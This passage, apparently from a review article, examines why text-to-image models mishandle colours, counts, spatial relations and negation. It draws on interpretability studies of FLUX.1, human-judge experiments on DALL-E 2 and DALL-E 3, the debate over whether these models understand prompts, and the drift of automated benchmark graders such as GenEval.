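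Mazur and colleagues found traces of leakage between words in FLUX.1. For "a red apple and a blue cup", features for the word "red" contributed weakly to the feature that draws blue areas. When the researchers greatly amplified such "red" features on 16 prompts, the blue object turned red in 25% of images and the surroundings turned red in 62.5%. Leakage can therefore colour the wrong object, but the experiment doesn't show how many ordinary errors it causes.

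A second cause is the object's usual colour. When asked for a white stop sign, FLUX.1 often draws a red one, because features for the words "stop sign" also activate the feature for red. Over eight prompts of this kind, the unmodified model produced the requested colour in 36% of images. Suppressing the red feature raised this to 56%, and also suppressing three related text features raised it to 82%. But suppressing all four features destroyed the object in 14% of images. These included every image of a blue strawberry, which suggests that red is part of how the model represents a strawberry.

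### Counting

*Right Looks, Wrong Reasons* (Vatsa, Bharati and Singh, 2026), a survey of errors in image generators, attributes miscounting to the transformer's design, in which attention processes everything in parallel and no component counts objects one after another. It reports that errors grow with the requested number n roughly as n^β, with β between 1.2 and 1.5, so doubling the number makes the error about 2.3 to 2.8 times as large.

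Mazur and colleagues looked inside FLUX.1 for a feature that counts objects. They found a feature that responded five times as strongly to five apples as to one, but about equally to three and to five. The feature looks more like a signal for "several" than a count. On the text side, "three" mainly activated a feature for three, but "five" activated a mixture of features for the numbers from two to eight.

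Strengthening the feature for "five" should help if a vague signal is the whole problem. The researchers tried this on 16 prompts that asked for five objects, using five seeds per prompt.

| Number word amplified | Average number of objects drawn |
|---|---|
| None | 5.31 |
| Three | 4.33 |
| Four | 5.49 |
| Five | 6.44 |
| Seven | 8.05 |

Words for larger numbers always produced more objects, but amplifying "five" moved the average count further from five. The model seems to represent relative but not exact quantity. Only one annotator counted the objects, but a vision-language model's count was within one of the annotator's in 96% of images.

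This suggests that FLUX.1 lacks an exact counter, but it doesn't show that a transformer couldn't learn one. Vatsa and colleagues also report that scenes with more than five objects make up less than 2% of training samples, so a lack of examples could also explain the rise in errors. Training the same architecture on many accurately captioned pictures of six to twelve objects would help distinguish the two explanations.

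### Positions and roles

Wang and colleagues traced how their small generators placed objects. One version represented each word as a fixed random vector plus a marker for its position in the sentence. In the first denoising step, one attention head, a unit that computes its own attention weights, attended to relation words such as "above" and marked where the first object should go. A later head attended to the word "square" and produced a square at the marked place. Removing the first head's access to the relation words cut the share of correct arrangements from 67% to 33%. Removing the second head's access to the object words cut the share of correct shapes from 90% to 76%.

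T5, the language model that also served as Imagen's text encoder, mixes information from the whole sentence into each word's vector. In the version that used T5, the image network learned to get the relation mainly from the second shape's vector, so hiding the word "above" made little difference. When the researchers replaced the relation component of that vector, the objects moved to match the new relation.

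This turned out to be fragile. Adding "the" before the second object, a form outside the training format, had the following effect:

| Text encoder | "the" added | Colours and shapes paired correctly | Also arranged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random vectors | No | 86% | 84% |
| Random vectors | Yes | 88% | 86% |
| T5 | No | 82% | 81% |
| T5 | Yes | 89% | 50% |

The extra word changed the second shape's vector, and the image network treated the change as a different position. Commercial models train on far more varied captions, so adding "the" alone is unlikely to change their layouts. But the experiment shows one way a harmless rewording can change a layout. Two models that scored almost equally on familiar prompts also differed greatly on the reworded one.

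FLUX.1 also has usable position signals. Mazur and colleagues found text features for "left" and "right". Strengthening "right" and weakening "left" moved a red object from the left half to the right half in 85% of images. Larger changes soon ruined the images.

Relations such as "chasing" depend on who does what. Asked for a mouse chasing a cat, many models draw the cat chasing the mouse. Malakouti and Kovashka (2025), in *Role Bias in Diffusion Models*, call this role collapse. *Skews in the Phenomenon Space Hinder Generalization in Text-to-Image Generation* (2024) compares a relation to a function whose arguments are roles, such as chaser and chased. If cats do nearly all the chasing in the training pictures, a model can correctly draw a cat chasing a mouse without learning to assign roles from the prompt.

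Malakouti and Kovashka tested this explanation with a fine-tuning method called ReBind. They noticed models could often draw intermediate combinations, such as a mouse chasing a boy, where no common reversed version competes with the request. They report that simple fine-tuning on such combinations can significantly reduce role collapse. Since this changes only the training, the architecture can't be the sole cause of the reversals.

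Relations may take longer to learn. The generators that Wang and colleagues trained learned colours first, then shapes, then how to pair the two, and finally spatial relations. *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively* (Okawa and colleagues, 2023) had found, using synthetic pictures of single objects, that the ability to combine attributes depended on the product of the separate abilities. If a picture needs three abilities and each works half the time, 12.5% of pictures come out right. If each works 90% of the time, 73% do. A model can therefore fail at a combination for much of its training and then improve quickly.

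### Negation

Captions usually describe what is in a picture. Vatsa and colleagues report explicit negation in about 0.4% of captions in MS COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs, and in 0.6% to 2.5% of captions in three larger web collections. In such data, the word "cat" almost always appears with a picture of a cat, so a network trained on it rarely has to learn what "without a cat" should look like.

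FLUX.1's text features do reflect the word "without". For the prompt "a room without a cat", Mazur and colleagues found active features that also respond to "empty" and "abandoned", but these features had little effect on the picture. The cat was absent from 7 of 80 images without intervention, from 10 of 80 when the researchers amplified the emptiness features, and from all 80 when they suppressed the text features for "cat". The word "cat" thus led the model to draw a cat despite the "without", so users may do better not to mention the unwanted object.

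But the same model can suppress one concept in favour of another. Mazur and colleagues identified a feature that is active on the word "dog" and appears to suppress cat features. Weakening the dog features alone turned a dog into a cat in 1 of 36 images. Weakening them less, but also reversing the suppressing feature, turned a dog into a cat in 13 of 36. The two tests weakened the dog features by different amounts, so they don't isolate the suppressing feature's effect. Still, they suggest that an attention-based model can learn to keep something out of a picture, even though FLUX.1 mostly failed to do this for "without".

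### What a probe can prove

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a network's internal values without changing the network. *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) found that simple probes could recover depth, and which parts of the image were foreground or background, from Stable Diffusion's internal values. Those values therefore contain more about a scene than a list of pixel colours would.

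A successful probe shows that information is present in a form the probe can read, but not that the network uses it. The probe may also be detecting something that merely accompanies the property of interest. Wu and Summa give an example. They measured the error in predicting the vector for a whole prompt from the vectors for its parts, such as "blue" and "pizza". This score separated common combinations from rare ones perfectly. But a baseline that used only frequency reached 0.79 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, so much of the contrast could reflect how rare the combinations were.

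Their score did predict binding failures among the rare prompts, at 0.85 on the same scale. But in their six-prompt comparison, changing the text vectors to reduce the measured problem didn't improve the colours. Similarly, attention best distinguished common from rare combinations in one part of the denoising network, but boosting attention helped most on average in a different part.

In *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers*, Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) used a probe and then an intervention that did help. They studied FLUX.1 dev, a sibling of the schnell model, with prompts such as "a photo of a car and a book". Their best probe used the internal vector for "book" to predict, with 91% accuracy, whether the book would be missing from the finished picture. They then calculated the average difference between the vectors for missing and present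 objects, and pushed the vectors toward "missing" while the model was generating the picture.

This made the model more likely to draw the object. Scores rose from 0.81 to 0.92 on two-object prompts and from 0.18 to 0.40 on six-object prompts. A second model, Stable Diffusion 3.5, also improved. Colour binding in FLUX.1 barely changed, from 0.79 to 0.80. Baek and colleagues attribute the effect to a stronger internal signal that something is missing. But the vectors they changed also help set how much attention a word receives, so the change may just have made the word more prominent.

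### Is the architecture the limit?

Vatsa and colleagues go much further, arguing from these failures that current architectures can't handle prompts that combine counts, relations and negations, and that larger models won't solve the problem. In their example, a model that satisfies each of three requirements 70% of the time would satisfy all three 34% of the time if the requirements were independent, but interference between them lowers this to about 20%.

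The paper attributes the failure to a lack of negations in the training data, continuous attention that doesn't suit discrete logic, and evaluation metrics that reward plausible pictures over correct ones. It names DALL-E 3, Stable Diffusion, Imagen and Parti among the leading models, and the versions it discusses date from 2022 to 2024. None of these plans a picture and checks the result as ChatGPT Images 2.0 does.

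Web captions rarely contain negations, which is a plausible reason that models trained on them mishandle negation. The percentages are less informative about DALL-E 3, whose training captions were mostly machine-written. Those captions may also rarely mention absent objects, but the web figures don't measure that. A lack of training examples is a reason to change the data, and it does not establish what the same architecture could learn from better examples.

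The evidence for the attention argument is weaker. Diffusion transformers learned the relations in Wang and colleagues' task well, although it had only three shapes, two colours and eight relations. Large language models use the same kind of continuous attention and handle negation and counting in text much better than image generators do in pictures. Language models can also write out intermediate steps, so image generators may lack a way to work in steps rather than a different kind of attention. Vatsa and colleagues add that satisfying many spatial constraints at once is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case quickly. But this applies to any method, including a conventional drawing program, and does little to explain failures on simple prompts such as three apples beside a vase.

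A poor metric can hide failures and lead developers to favor attractive pictures, but it makes a model draw wrong pictures only if developers train on it or use it to choose models. Human judges also assessed whether Imagen's images matched difficult prompts, so its developers measured more than plausibility.

Vatsa and colleagues cite two papers for their claim about scaling, one on DALL-E 3 and one on Stable Diffusion 3. The main experiments in the DALL-E 3 paper tested better captions, not larger models. In 2022, enlarging Parti and enlarging Imagen's text encoder both made images match their prompts better. Those gains don't prove that larger models would fix failures on prompts with several requirements, but they make that hard to rule out from the two cited papers.

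A more recent result fits part of Vatsa and colleagues' argument. *EPIC* used a small version of FLUX.2 without changing its parameters. A program turned each prompt into a fixed list of requirements, checked every picture against it, and then edited the picture or generated a new one. The prompt-level score on the GenEval2 benchmark rose from 34% to 71%, with an average of 13.6 runs of the image model per prompt. Generating 32 pictures and keeping an automatic grader's top choice reached only 42%. The generator could therefore satisfy many prompts that it seldom satisfied on the first try. But it needed an explicit list of requirements from outside, which is close to the combination of neural networks and symbolic methods that Vatsa and colleagues recommend. Their argument is stronger for a single pass through an image generator than for a whole system built around one.

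### How far the older findings carry over

Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL use one-way cross-attention, in which pieces of the picture attend to the words. FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3.5 use joint attention, in which words and pieces of the picture attend to each other, so the vector for "book" changes as the book appears or fails to appear. A repair that works at one point in the older design may therefore have no exact equivalent in the newer one.

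The broader causes carry over better. Leakage between colour words and the pull of an object's usual colour both appear in FLUX.1. Timing also matters in the newer design. Mazur and colleagues traced the influences on selected picture features and found that the text's share fell from 90% in the first of the four steps to 5% in the last. Suppressing "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72% of images, but suppressing it in the last two removed it from none. Stable Diffusion 3.5 showed a smaller shift in the same direction. If a colour or position is wrong once the layout has settled, the prompt can do little to correct it.

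Much less is known about image editing, now a main use of these products. *Vision-Language Binding in In-Context Image Generation* (2026) notes that earlier interpretability work concentrated on pictures made from text alone. The interventions described here also tested only diffusion models with a separate text encoder, not unified models. The parameters of ChatGPT's image generator and Nano Banana aren't public, so outside researchers can only vary the prompts and judge the pictures.

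## Experiments with human judges and the dispute over understanding

Researchers who can't inspect a model's internals can still show its pictures to people and ask whether they match the prompt. Critics and psychologists began doing this soon after OpenAI released DALL-E 2 in April 2022, and their results started an ongoing argument. Some take the models' errors as a sign that the models don't understand what the words mean. Others expected the errors to disappear as the models improved, and many have since disappeared.

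### The first tests of DALL-E 2

In *A very preliminary analysis of DALL-E 2*, Marcus, Davis and Aaronson (2022) wrote 14 prompts meant to be much harder than the ones people were showing off at the time. DALL-E 2 made ten images for each prompt, and the three researchers judged the results themselves. Five of the prompts produced at least one image that satisfied the whole request, but no prompt produced ten.

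DALL-E 2 almost always drew every object when a prompt named only two or three, and it usually showed each requested property somewhere, though not always on the right object. It did worse on relations between objects. One prompt described a donkey and an octopus holding the two ends of a rope while a cat jumped over it. All ten pictures contained a donkey, a cat, a rope and some many-legged creature, but none showed more than one of the relations correctly. Another prompt, "An old man is talking to his parents", implies that the parents are older than the man, but none of the pictures showed two people older than him.

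Results from such small samples can vary widely. When Marcus and colleagues asked for a couple caught in the rain "with no umbrellas", six of ten photographic images were right. Five of ten were right when they asked for an oil painting, but only two of ten when they tried again with the same or nearly the same wording. They also noted that judging a system by the best of ten images is fair for a graphic artist but not for a safety-critical application.

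*Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) reports an experiment in which 169 people recruited online, rather than the researchers themselves, judged the generated images. Conwell and Ullman chose 15 relations that research on human cognition treats as basic. Eight were physical, such as "in", "on" and "under", and seven involved agents, such as "pushing" and "helping". They made five prompts per relation by picking objects and agents at random from a list of 12, and collected 18 images per prompt, or 1,350 in all. Each participant saw ten grids of 18 images and clicked on every image that matched the sentence above the grid.

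On average, 22.2% of the people who saw an image accepted it as matching its prompt, and no relation averaged above 50%. Acceptance was lower for physical relations (16.9%) than for relations between agents (28.4%). Conwell and Ullman suggested that people may be generous with a word like "helping", which can fit almost any picture of two figures close together.

These averages hide large differences between prompts. Participants accepted the pictures for "a child touching a bowl" 87% of the time, but those for "a monkey touching an iguana" only 11% of the time. Conwell and Ullman took this to suggest that the successes came from familiar scenes in the training pictures, not from a grasp of "touching". They made the same argument from the fact that DALL-E 2 easily drew a spoon in a cup but not a cup on a spoon. This second comparison is weaker evidence because it changes the preposition as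 well as the order, and a cup balanced on a spoon would look odd in anyone's drawing. The experiment also didn't have participants rate pictures that people had drawn for the same prompts, so it's hard to say how far 22% is from what a person would score.

### Relations, negations and numbers in DALL-E 3

*Relations, Negations, and Numbers* (Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman, 2024) reports similar experiments on DALL-E 3 with 178 participants. By then, a language model rewrote users' prompts before the image model received them, so the researchers instructed the system to leave their prompts unchanged. For negation, they also tested the rewritten prompts.

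| What the prompt asked for | Average share of judges who accepted an image |
|---|---|
| A physical relation, such as "a potato under a spoon" | 45% |
| "Something that is not a potato", prompt unchanged | 12% |
| The same request after rewriting | 41% |
| One object | about 75% |
| Six objects | about 9% |

The 45% for physical relations was a large gain on DALL-E 2's 16.9%, but Conwell and colleagues suspected that much of it came from the training data. As an indirect check, they looked up how often the two halves of each prompt, such as "a potato under" and "under a spoon", appear in Google's collection of books. Judges tended to accept more images when the wording was more common, with a correlation of 0.43. This estimate is rough because there were only 35 prompts, and the plausible range is 0.11 to 0.63.

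Rewriting prompts helped with negation less than it could have. The surest fix is to name a different object and leave out the unwanted one, so that "something that is not a potato" becomes "an apple", but the language model did this in only about 13% of its rewrites. In 71%, it suggested other objects but still mentioned the potato, which then often stayed in the picture. FLUX.1 likewise tends to draw a cat when the prompt includes "without a cat".

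When prompts specified a number of objects, performance dropped sharply at four. Conwell and colleagues then requested pictures of as many as 96 objects and used 12 object-detection programs to count them. DALL-E 3 drew too many objects when asked for up to about 48. The pictures for two requested numbers were clearly distinct only when one number was at least about 3.3 times the other. Infants and many animals also judge large quantities approximately, though far more precisely than DALL-E 3. The researchers warned against inferring that DALL-E 3 has the same mechanism.

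They also tested a system with an explicit planning step, in which GPT-4 turned each prompt into a layout of labelled boxes and a version of Stable Diffusion filled them in. Judges accepted its images 29% of the time, a much lower rate than for DALL-E 3. For a blanket covering a potato, the layout put the potato's box inside the blanket's box, and the image model drew a potato lying on a blanket. Such a plan can help only with relations it can express.

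### Swapping subject and object

A model that follows the sentence should do about as well on "a rabbit chasing a tiger" as on "a tiger chasing a rabbit". Fu, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Compositional Scene Understanding in Multimodal Generative Models*, tested this on DALL-E 3. They began with Conwell and Ullman's 75 prompts from 2022, slightly rewording a third of them because of OpenAI's content rules. Agreement was higher than for DALL-E 2 on every relation, and for "on", "near" and "in" it rose from less than 40% to more than 80%. Conwell and colleagues had measured 68% for "near" on DALL-E 3 with other objects, so the choice of objects can shift a score considerably.

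Fu and colleagues then reversed 30 of the prompts, and agreement fell significantly. The drop was large for "on", "in" and "chasing", but close to zero for "helping" and for "near" and "touching", where reversing the prompt doesn't change its meaning. A model that draws two objects in their usual arrangement whatever the word order would produce roughly this pattern.

The more direct evidence on rarity is weak. Fu and colleagues used GPT-3 to calculate how probable each prompt was, and this correlated with agreement at only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. This doesn't refute the explanation, because the rarity of a prompt's wording is an imperfect measure of rarity in the training pictures. In a final experiment, the prompts joined three objects by two relations, as in "a spoon tied to a box, with the box near a cylinder", and most of these combinations got low agreement.

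### Old prompts on newer models

Marcus and Davis (2024), two of the critics, retested 17 prompts they had used in 2022, mostly about parts of objects, such as a rabbit with four ears or a violin without a bridge. They gave DALL-E 3, used through ChatGPT, three tries at each prompt and explained the mistake after every wrong picture. It failed all three tries on 13 prompts.

Davis (2025) repeated the test in July 2025 with GPT-4o's built-in generator, in *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*. He counted 11 earlier failures, not 13, and found that only four remained. GPT-4o now drew the rabbit with four ears and the violin without a bridge, but it still couldn't replace an aeroplane's wings with an eagle's, and it drew a bicycle without wheels but with a broken chain. Davis called the model "very substantially improved", which carries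 some weight from a longstanding critic who graded the pictures himself.

#### The bet

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, predicted in 2022 that such problems would soon go away. A commenter named Vitor replied that solving them would take a real internal model of the world, and the two bet on it that June. Alexander gives the stake as $100 in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, while Surge AI, a data-labelling company that later helped judge the pictures, gives it as $3,000.

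The bet used five prompts, each with details that a model could easily attach to the wrong thing. One described a fox wearing lipstick in the arms of an astronaut, and another a woman in a library with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth. Alexander would win if, by 1 June 2025, a model got every detail right in at least one of ten images for three of the five prompts.

| Date | Model | Prompts satisfied | Judge |
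|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 | Alexander |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 | Surge AI |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 | Surge AI |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 | Alexander |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 | Alexander, and Gwern as agreed referee |

The two rows for September 2022 concern the same pictures. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander (2022) declared victory but added that he didn't want to claim Imagen had fully mastered compositionality. Surge AI's raters accepted only the cat in a top hat. They thought the bell on the llama's tail looked more like a globe and the red basketball was closer to orange, and Alexander withdrew his claim. The crowd forecast on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) stood at 90%, but the question resolved no. The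 count still depended on the judge in late 2024, when *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with imagen 3*, a LessWrong post, credited Imagen 3 with four of the five prompts.

The terms allowed an unreliable model to win. A model that got each scene right only 6.7% of the time would produce at least one correct image in ten tries about half the time, giving it an even chance of winning. But Alexander reports that GPT-4o's five winning images all came on the first try. If it had succeeded only half the time on each prompt, the chance of five in a row would have been about 3%. GPT-4o therefore probably did much better than the bet required, at least on these prompts.

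#### The horse and the astronaut

The best-known test prompt comes from Marcus's May 2022 essay *Horse rides astronaut*. Pictures of an astronaut riding a horse had become an emblem of the new image generators. Marcus pointed out that Google's Imagen had failed in four attempts to draw a horse riding an astronaut, although Google was advertising the system's deep understanding of language. In June 2025 he tried the prompt on Imagen 4, and *Image generation* reports that all four attempts failed. *It's like déjà vu all over again* reports that Google's Gemini produced the picture only after several rounds of dialogue, and then in one image out of three.

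In April 2026, ChatGPT Images 2.0 correctly drew a horse riding an astronaut in both its instant and thinking modes, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. But the prompt was far more explicit than the original phrase. It put the key words in capitals, described the astronaut as a kind of saddle and ruled out the opposite reading. The test showed that the system could draw the scene from detailed instructions, which is less than Marcus had asked for.

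An example that Willison (2026) posted the same month comes closer. The same model received a prompt for a horse riding an astronaut who rides a pelican that rides a bicycle, with no capitals or warnings about who was on top. The picture shows all four in the right order, plus an unrequested road sign. It is only one image, and the prompt combines two well-known test cases, but the full combination was probably not in any training set.

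The same model did worse on a less famous prompt. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can't Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asks each new image generator for a spider without its left front leg. Images 2.0 came closer than any earlier system, but it removed the wrong leg.

### Human ratings of recent systems

These one-off tests can't establish a success rate, and larger studies now often use human judges mainly to check an automatic grader. For *SANEval* (2026), domain experts rather than crowdworkers gave scores from 1 to 5 to images generated from prompts about positions, numbers and attributes. Averaged over five categories, the summary scores were 0.90 for GPT Image 1 and 0.84 for Nano Banana, and Imagen 4 Ultra scored slightly higher than both. All three models date from 2025. These scores can't be compared with the 22% for DALL-E 2, because a five-point scale gives partial credit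 to a picture with one mistake, while Conwell and Ullman's judges had to accept or reject each picture.

In *NegT2IBench* (2026), 36 annotators answered a yes-or-no question about each object and statement in 600 images, with three people per image. An image passed only if every answer was right, with no partial credit. Here too, the labels served to validate the grader. Neither set of ratings compares an unusual scene with its everyday counterpart, the comparison that bears most directly on understanding.

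### What the errors say about understanding

Marcus and Davis concluded from their tests that the link between language and images "remains superficial and unpredictable" in current systems, and that fixing it may take entirely new approaches to learning language. Vatsa and colleagues make a similar claim about the architecture in their survey. Conwell and Ullman made the weaker claim that the models "do not yet" grasp basic relations. By their criterion, someone who understands "on" can apply it to any two objects, so a model that succeeds only with familiar pairs has learned the pairs and not the relation. The failures therefore suggest that even the correct pictures came from memory of similar scenes.

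Alexander rejects the distinction between matching patterns and understanding. He argues that models move from shallow patterns to deeper ones, and that people call it real understanding once the patterns are as deep as those humans can match. If so, an error that disappears in the next model reflected only a difference in degree. He had noted in June 2022 that most of the flaws Marcus listed in early GPT models soon disappeared. Alexander (2022) quotes Marcus as agreeing that the probability of a right answer on any given example had gone up.

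Marcus also concedes that Alexander won the bet, but doubts that the win shows much. His main objection in *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* is that the five prompts had been public for three years. They could have entered the training data, and a company could have had contractors produce extra examples of that kind. He cares about whether the general problem persists when the wording is new. He asked GPT-4o for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels, and it failed all four times.

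Training on famous prompts could explain some of the improvement, but the timing doesn't fit well. The horse and astronaut prompt had been notorious for three years when Imagen 4 failed it. The bet's prompts had been public for a year and a half when DALL-E 3 satisfied two of them. The prompts about body parts had been public for two years when DALL-E 3 failed most of them, so publication alone evidently didn't lead to quick fixes. Many of these prompts then began to work at about the same time, with GPT-4o's new generator, which suggests a broader change in the model. But OpenAI could have targeted these prompts in the months before the release, and outsiders can't check because the company hasn't published its training data.

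Alexander asked GPT-4o for a fox with lipstick, a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder with a key in its mouth, and the picture was not quite right. He compares this to a person who hears a long list once and can't keep all of it in mind, and he expects planning to solve the problem. But he admits that he can't prove the comparison, and that the model has access to the prompt throughout.

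Prompts like his fox and Marcus's stage don't help to decide between the two views, because they combine so many requirements that a model could handle each relation fairly well and still fail. If GPT-4o met each of ten independent requirements 85% of the time, it would get the whole picture right about one time in five, and four attempts in a row would all fail 42% of the time.

Other examples test knowledge more than language. In *ChatGPT's "powerful new image engine"*, Marcus shows a tandem bicycle with its parts in impossible places and takes it as evidence that the system doesn't understand how a bicycle works. He adds that the average human couldn't draw one correctly either. Someone who can't draw a bicycle's parts correctly may still understand spatial words such as "behind".

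Conwell and colleagues framed the question as one of competence (what a system could do in the right conditions) versus performance (what it does in a particular case). They found the two hard to separate in a model like DALL-E 3. If it draws the requested arrangement in a few images and a more common one in the rest, one could conclude either that it has the ability but usually defaults to the common arrangement, or that the few correct images were luck.

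### A test that could separate the two views

Reversed pairs of prompts can help resolve the dispute over understanding if researchers score the two halves of each pair together. "A rabbit chasing a tiger" and "a tiger chasing a rabbit" describe the same objects and the same relation, so they differ only in how familiar the arrangement is.

| What determines who chases whom | Usual order right | Reversed order right | Both right, one image each |
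|---|---|---|---|
| The most common scene | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| The sentence | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first two models have the same average score, so a single percentage can't distinguish a strong habit from chance. Closing the gap between the two orders wouldn't be enough to show understanding either, because a model performing at chance also has a gap of zero. Evidence of understanding in Conwell and Ullman's sense would be a high score on both orders for objects and relations that rarely appear together.

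To deal with leaked prompts, the researchers would have to pick the objects at random after the model's training ended and keep the list private. Judges would see each picture without its prompt and say who is chasing whom, which would also prevent the generous scoring that may have raised the results for "helping". Pictures drawn by people would show what score is attainable.

If the models rely on familiar scenes, they should keep doing much worse on the reversed prompts than on the familiar ones, even as average scores rise with each new model. If Alexander is right, the gap should shrink toward zero, and the remaining errors should depend on how much a prompt asks for rather than how unusual it is. Fu and colleagues came closest to such a test with their 30 pairs. They found a gap, but in DALL-E 3, a model from 2023. The successes of GPT-4o and Images 2.0 on single prompts are consistent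 with Alexander's prediction but don't establish it.

The test would have to run with and without prompt rewriting. On the deliberately hard prompts of *GenOlympiad* (2026), the strict score of OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 rose from 14.9 to 33.0 when GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote each prompt. If a system passes only with rewriting, the language model is interpreting the sentence and the image generator is following simpler instructions. Users have no reason to care which model does the interpreting, but it matters for any claim about what the image generator has learned.

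Marcus predicts that counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027. He may well be right, but someone who searches for failures will find them even in a very good model. If a model failed on 1% of prompts, someone who tried 300 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. His prediction could therefore come true for a model that gets both halves of nearly every pair right.

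## Automated benchmarks of image generators and their graders

Conwell and Ullman needed a large group of people to judge pictures from a single model. An automated benchmark uses a program, called a grader, instead. Researchers give each image generator a fixed list of prompts, and the grader decides whether each picture matches its prompt. A mistake by either the generator or the grader can therefore change the score.

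An automated benchmark needs prompts that are hard for the generators but produce pictures that are easy for the grader to judge. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) shows that a benchmark can meet both conditions when it is released and neither a few years later.

### Similarity scores, object detectors and questions

The simplest grader is CLIPScore, the cosine similarity between CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the picture. It works for any prompt, but a single number doesn't show what is wrong with a picture. It also shares CLIP's weakness in attribute binding, so a picture with the colours swapped can score almost as well as a correct one.

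*GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) replaced the single number with a series of checks. It has 553 prompts in six categories: one object, two objects, a count from two to four, a colour, a relative position, and two objects with different colours. An object detector, a program that finds and outlines objects in a picture, first looks for the objects named in the prompt. For "a photo of three apples", the grader counts the outlines labelled as apples with a confidence of at least 0.9. For positions, it compares the centres of the boxes around the two objects. For colours, it cuts out each object, turns the background grey and uses CLIP to choose among the colour names. A picture must pass every check, and a failed check shows what went wrong.

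The researchers compared these verdicts with the judgments of five people on each of 1,200 images. GenEval's verdicts matched people's judgments 83% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 88% of the time. CLIPScore reached 80%, helped by a pass mark that the researchers tuned for each category, but GenEval was 22 percentage points ahead on counting. The best generator they tested, IF-XL, satisfied 61% of the prompts overall. No model got more than 15% of the positions or 35% of the colour pairs right.

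GenEval's detector can recognize only 80 everyday categories, so it can't check for a flamingo or for one animal chasing another. Question answering removes this limit. In *TIFA* (2023), a language model breaks each prompt into simple questions, and a second model answers them by looking at the picture. For the cube and the ball, the questions might be whether there is a cube, whether it is red, and the same for the ball. *TIFA* includes 25,000 questions for 4,000 prompts. VQAScore instead puts the whole prompt into one question. Most newer benchmarks use a VLM judge in one of these two ways.

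### How GenEval's grader fell behind

The best GenEval scores have risen from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90, according to *GenOlympiad*. To test how reliable these scores still were, Kamath and colleagues had three people judge each GenEval picture from eight generators, for a total of 23,226 judgments. The table shows results for six of the generators, all using the original prompts.

| Generator | Score from GenEval's grader | Score from people |
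|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| SDXL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
| FLUX.1 dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Bagel | 78.8% | 87.7% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The grader's score was nearly right for the oldest model but off by 17.7 points for Nano Banana. It also ranked Nano Banana below Bagel and Qwen-Image, while people ranked it first. Research papers often report gains of two or three points on this benchmark, far less than the grader's error on Nano Banana.

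Kamath and colleagues call this benchmark drift and attribute it to changes in the generated pictures. The grader relies on a 2021 CLIP model and a detector trained on an older photo collection, and both work poorly on pictures from newer generators. Some of the grader's rules were also crude from the start. For example, it is likely to reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the objects' bounding boxes overlap too much. This rule did little harm when generators rarely positioned objects correctly.

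A fixed error rate in the grader could explain much of the gap. Suppose the grader misjudges 17% of pictures, correct and incorrect alike, which matches its 83% agreement with people in 2023. When 42.5% of pictures are correct, the wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected pictures nearly cancel out, and the grader's score is 45%. When 93.1% are correct, there are few wrong acceptances to offset the wrong rejections, and the score is 78%. Both figures are close to those in the table. The error rate must also depend on the pictures themselves, since people rated Qwen-Image and Nano Banana almost equally, but the grader's scores for them differed by six points.

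*EPIC*, the method that checks and corrects pictures against a list of requirements, provides a second audit. It scored 90.0% on GenEval, and its developers gave the 227 pictures marked as failures to GPT-5.5, which judged 190 of them (84%) correct. The detector had missed a blue carrot and a black teddy bear, for example. If GPT-5.5 was right and every picture that passed was also correct, the true score was about 98%. The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how many incorrect pictures GenEval passed, and it used another VLM judge instead of people.

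Good image generators now score almost the same on GenEval, even when people judge the pictures. Kamath and colleagues class four models as state of the art: FLUX.1 dev, Bagel, Qwen-Image and Nano Banana. When a language model expanded the prompts first, people accepted between 94.8% and 96.7% of the pictures from each model.

### Longer prompts and softer scores

GenEval 2 has 800 prompts that combine 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), nine relations, and counts from two to seven. A program picks the combinations largely at random, so it produces prompts that few training pictures can match, such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". Kamath and colleagues measure a prompt's length in atoms. "Three pink pigs jumping over a sheep" has five: the number, the colour, the pigs, the jumping and the sheep. Each length from three to ten atoms has 100 prompts.

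When people checked each atom separately, the best generators of late 2025 got 85.3% of the atoms right, but the highest score for whole prompts was 35.8%. This gap is roughly what we would expect if a generator met each requirement independently of the others. A generator that meets each of ten requirements 95% of the time would then meet all ten only 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of the time. To get 90% of such prompts right, it would have to meet each requirement about 99% of the time. If every atom in GenEval 2 had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, the average score over the eight prompt lengths would be 38%, close to the observed 35.8%. These scores therefore show little sign of the extra interference between requirements that Vatsa and colleagues described, though the averages mix easy atoms with hard ones.

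In *EPIC*'s tests, the small FLUX.2 model's scores varied widely by type of atom: 96% on objects, 89% on attributes, 75% on positions, 58% on counts and 38% on verbs such as "chasing". A prompt with one verb would therefore succeed less than 40% of the time even if the model got everything else right.

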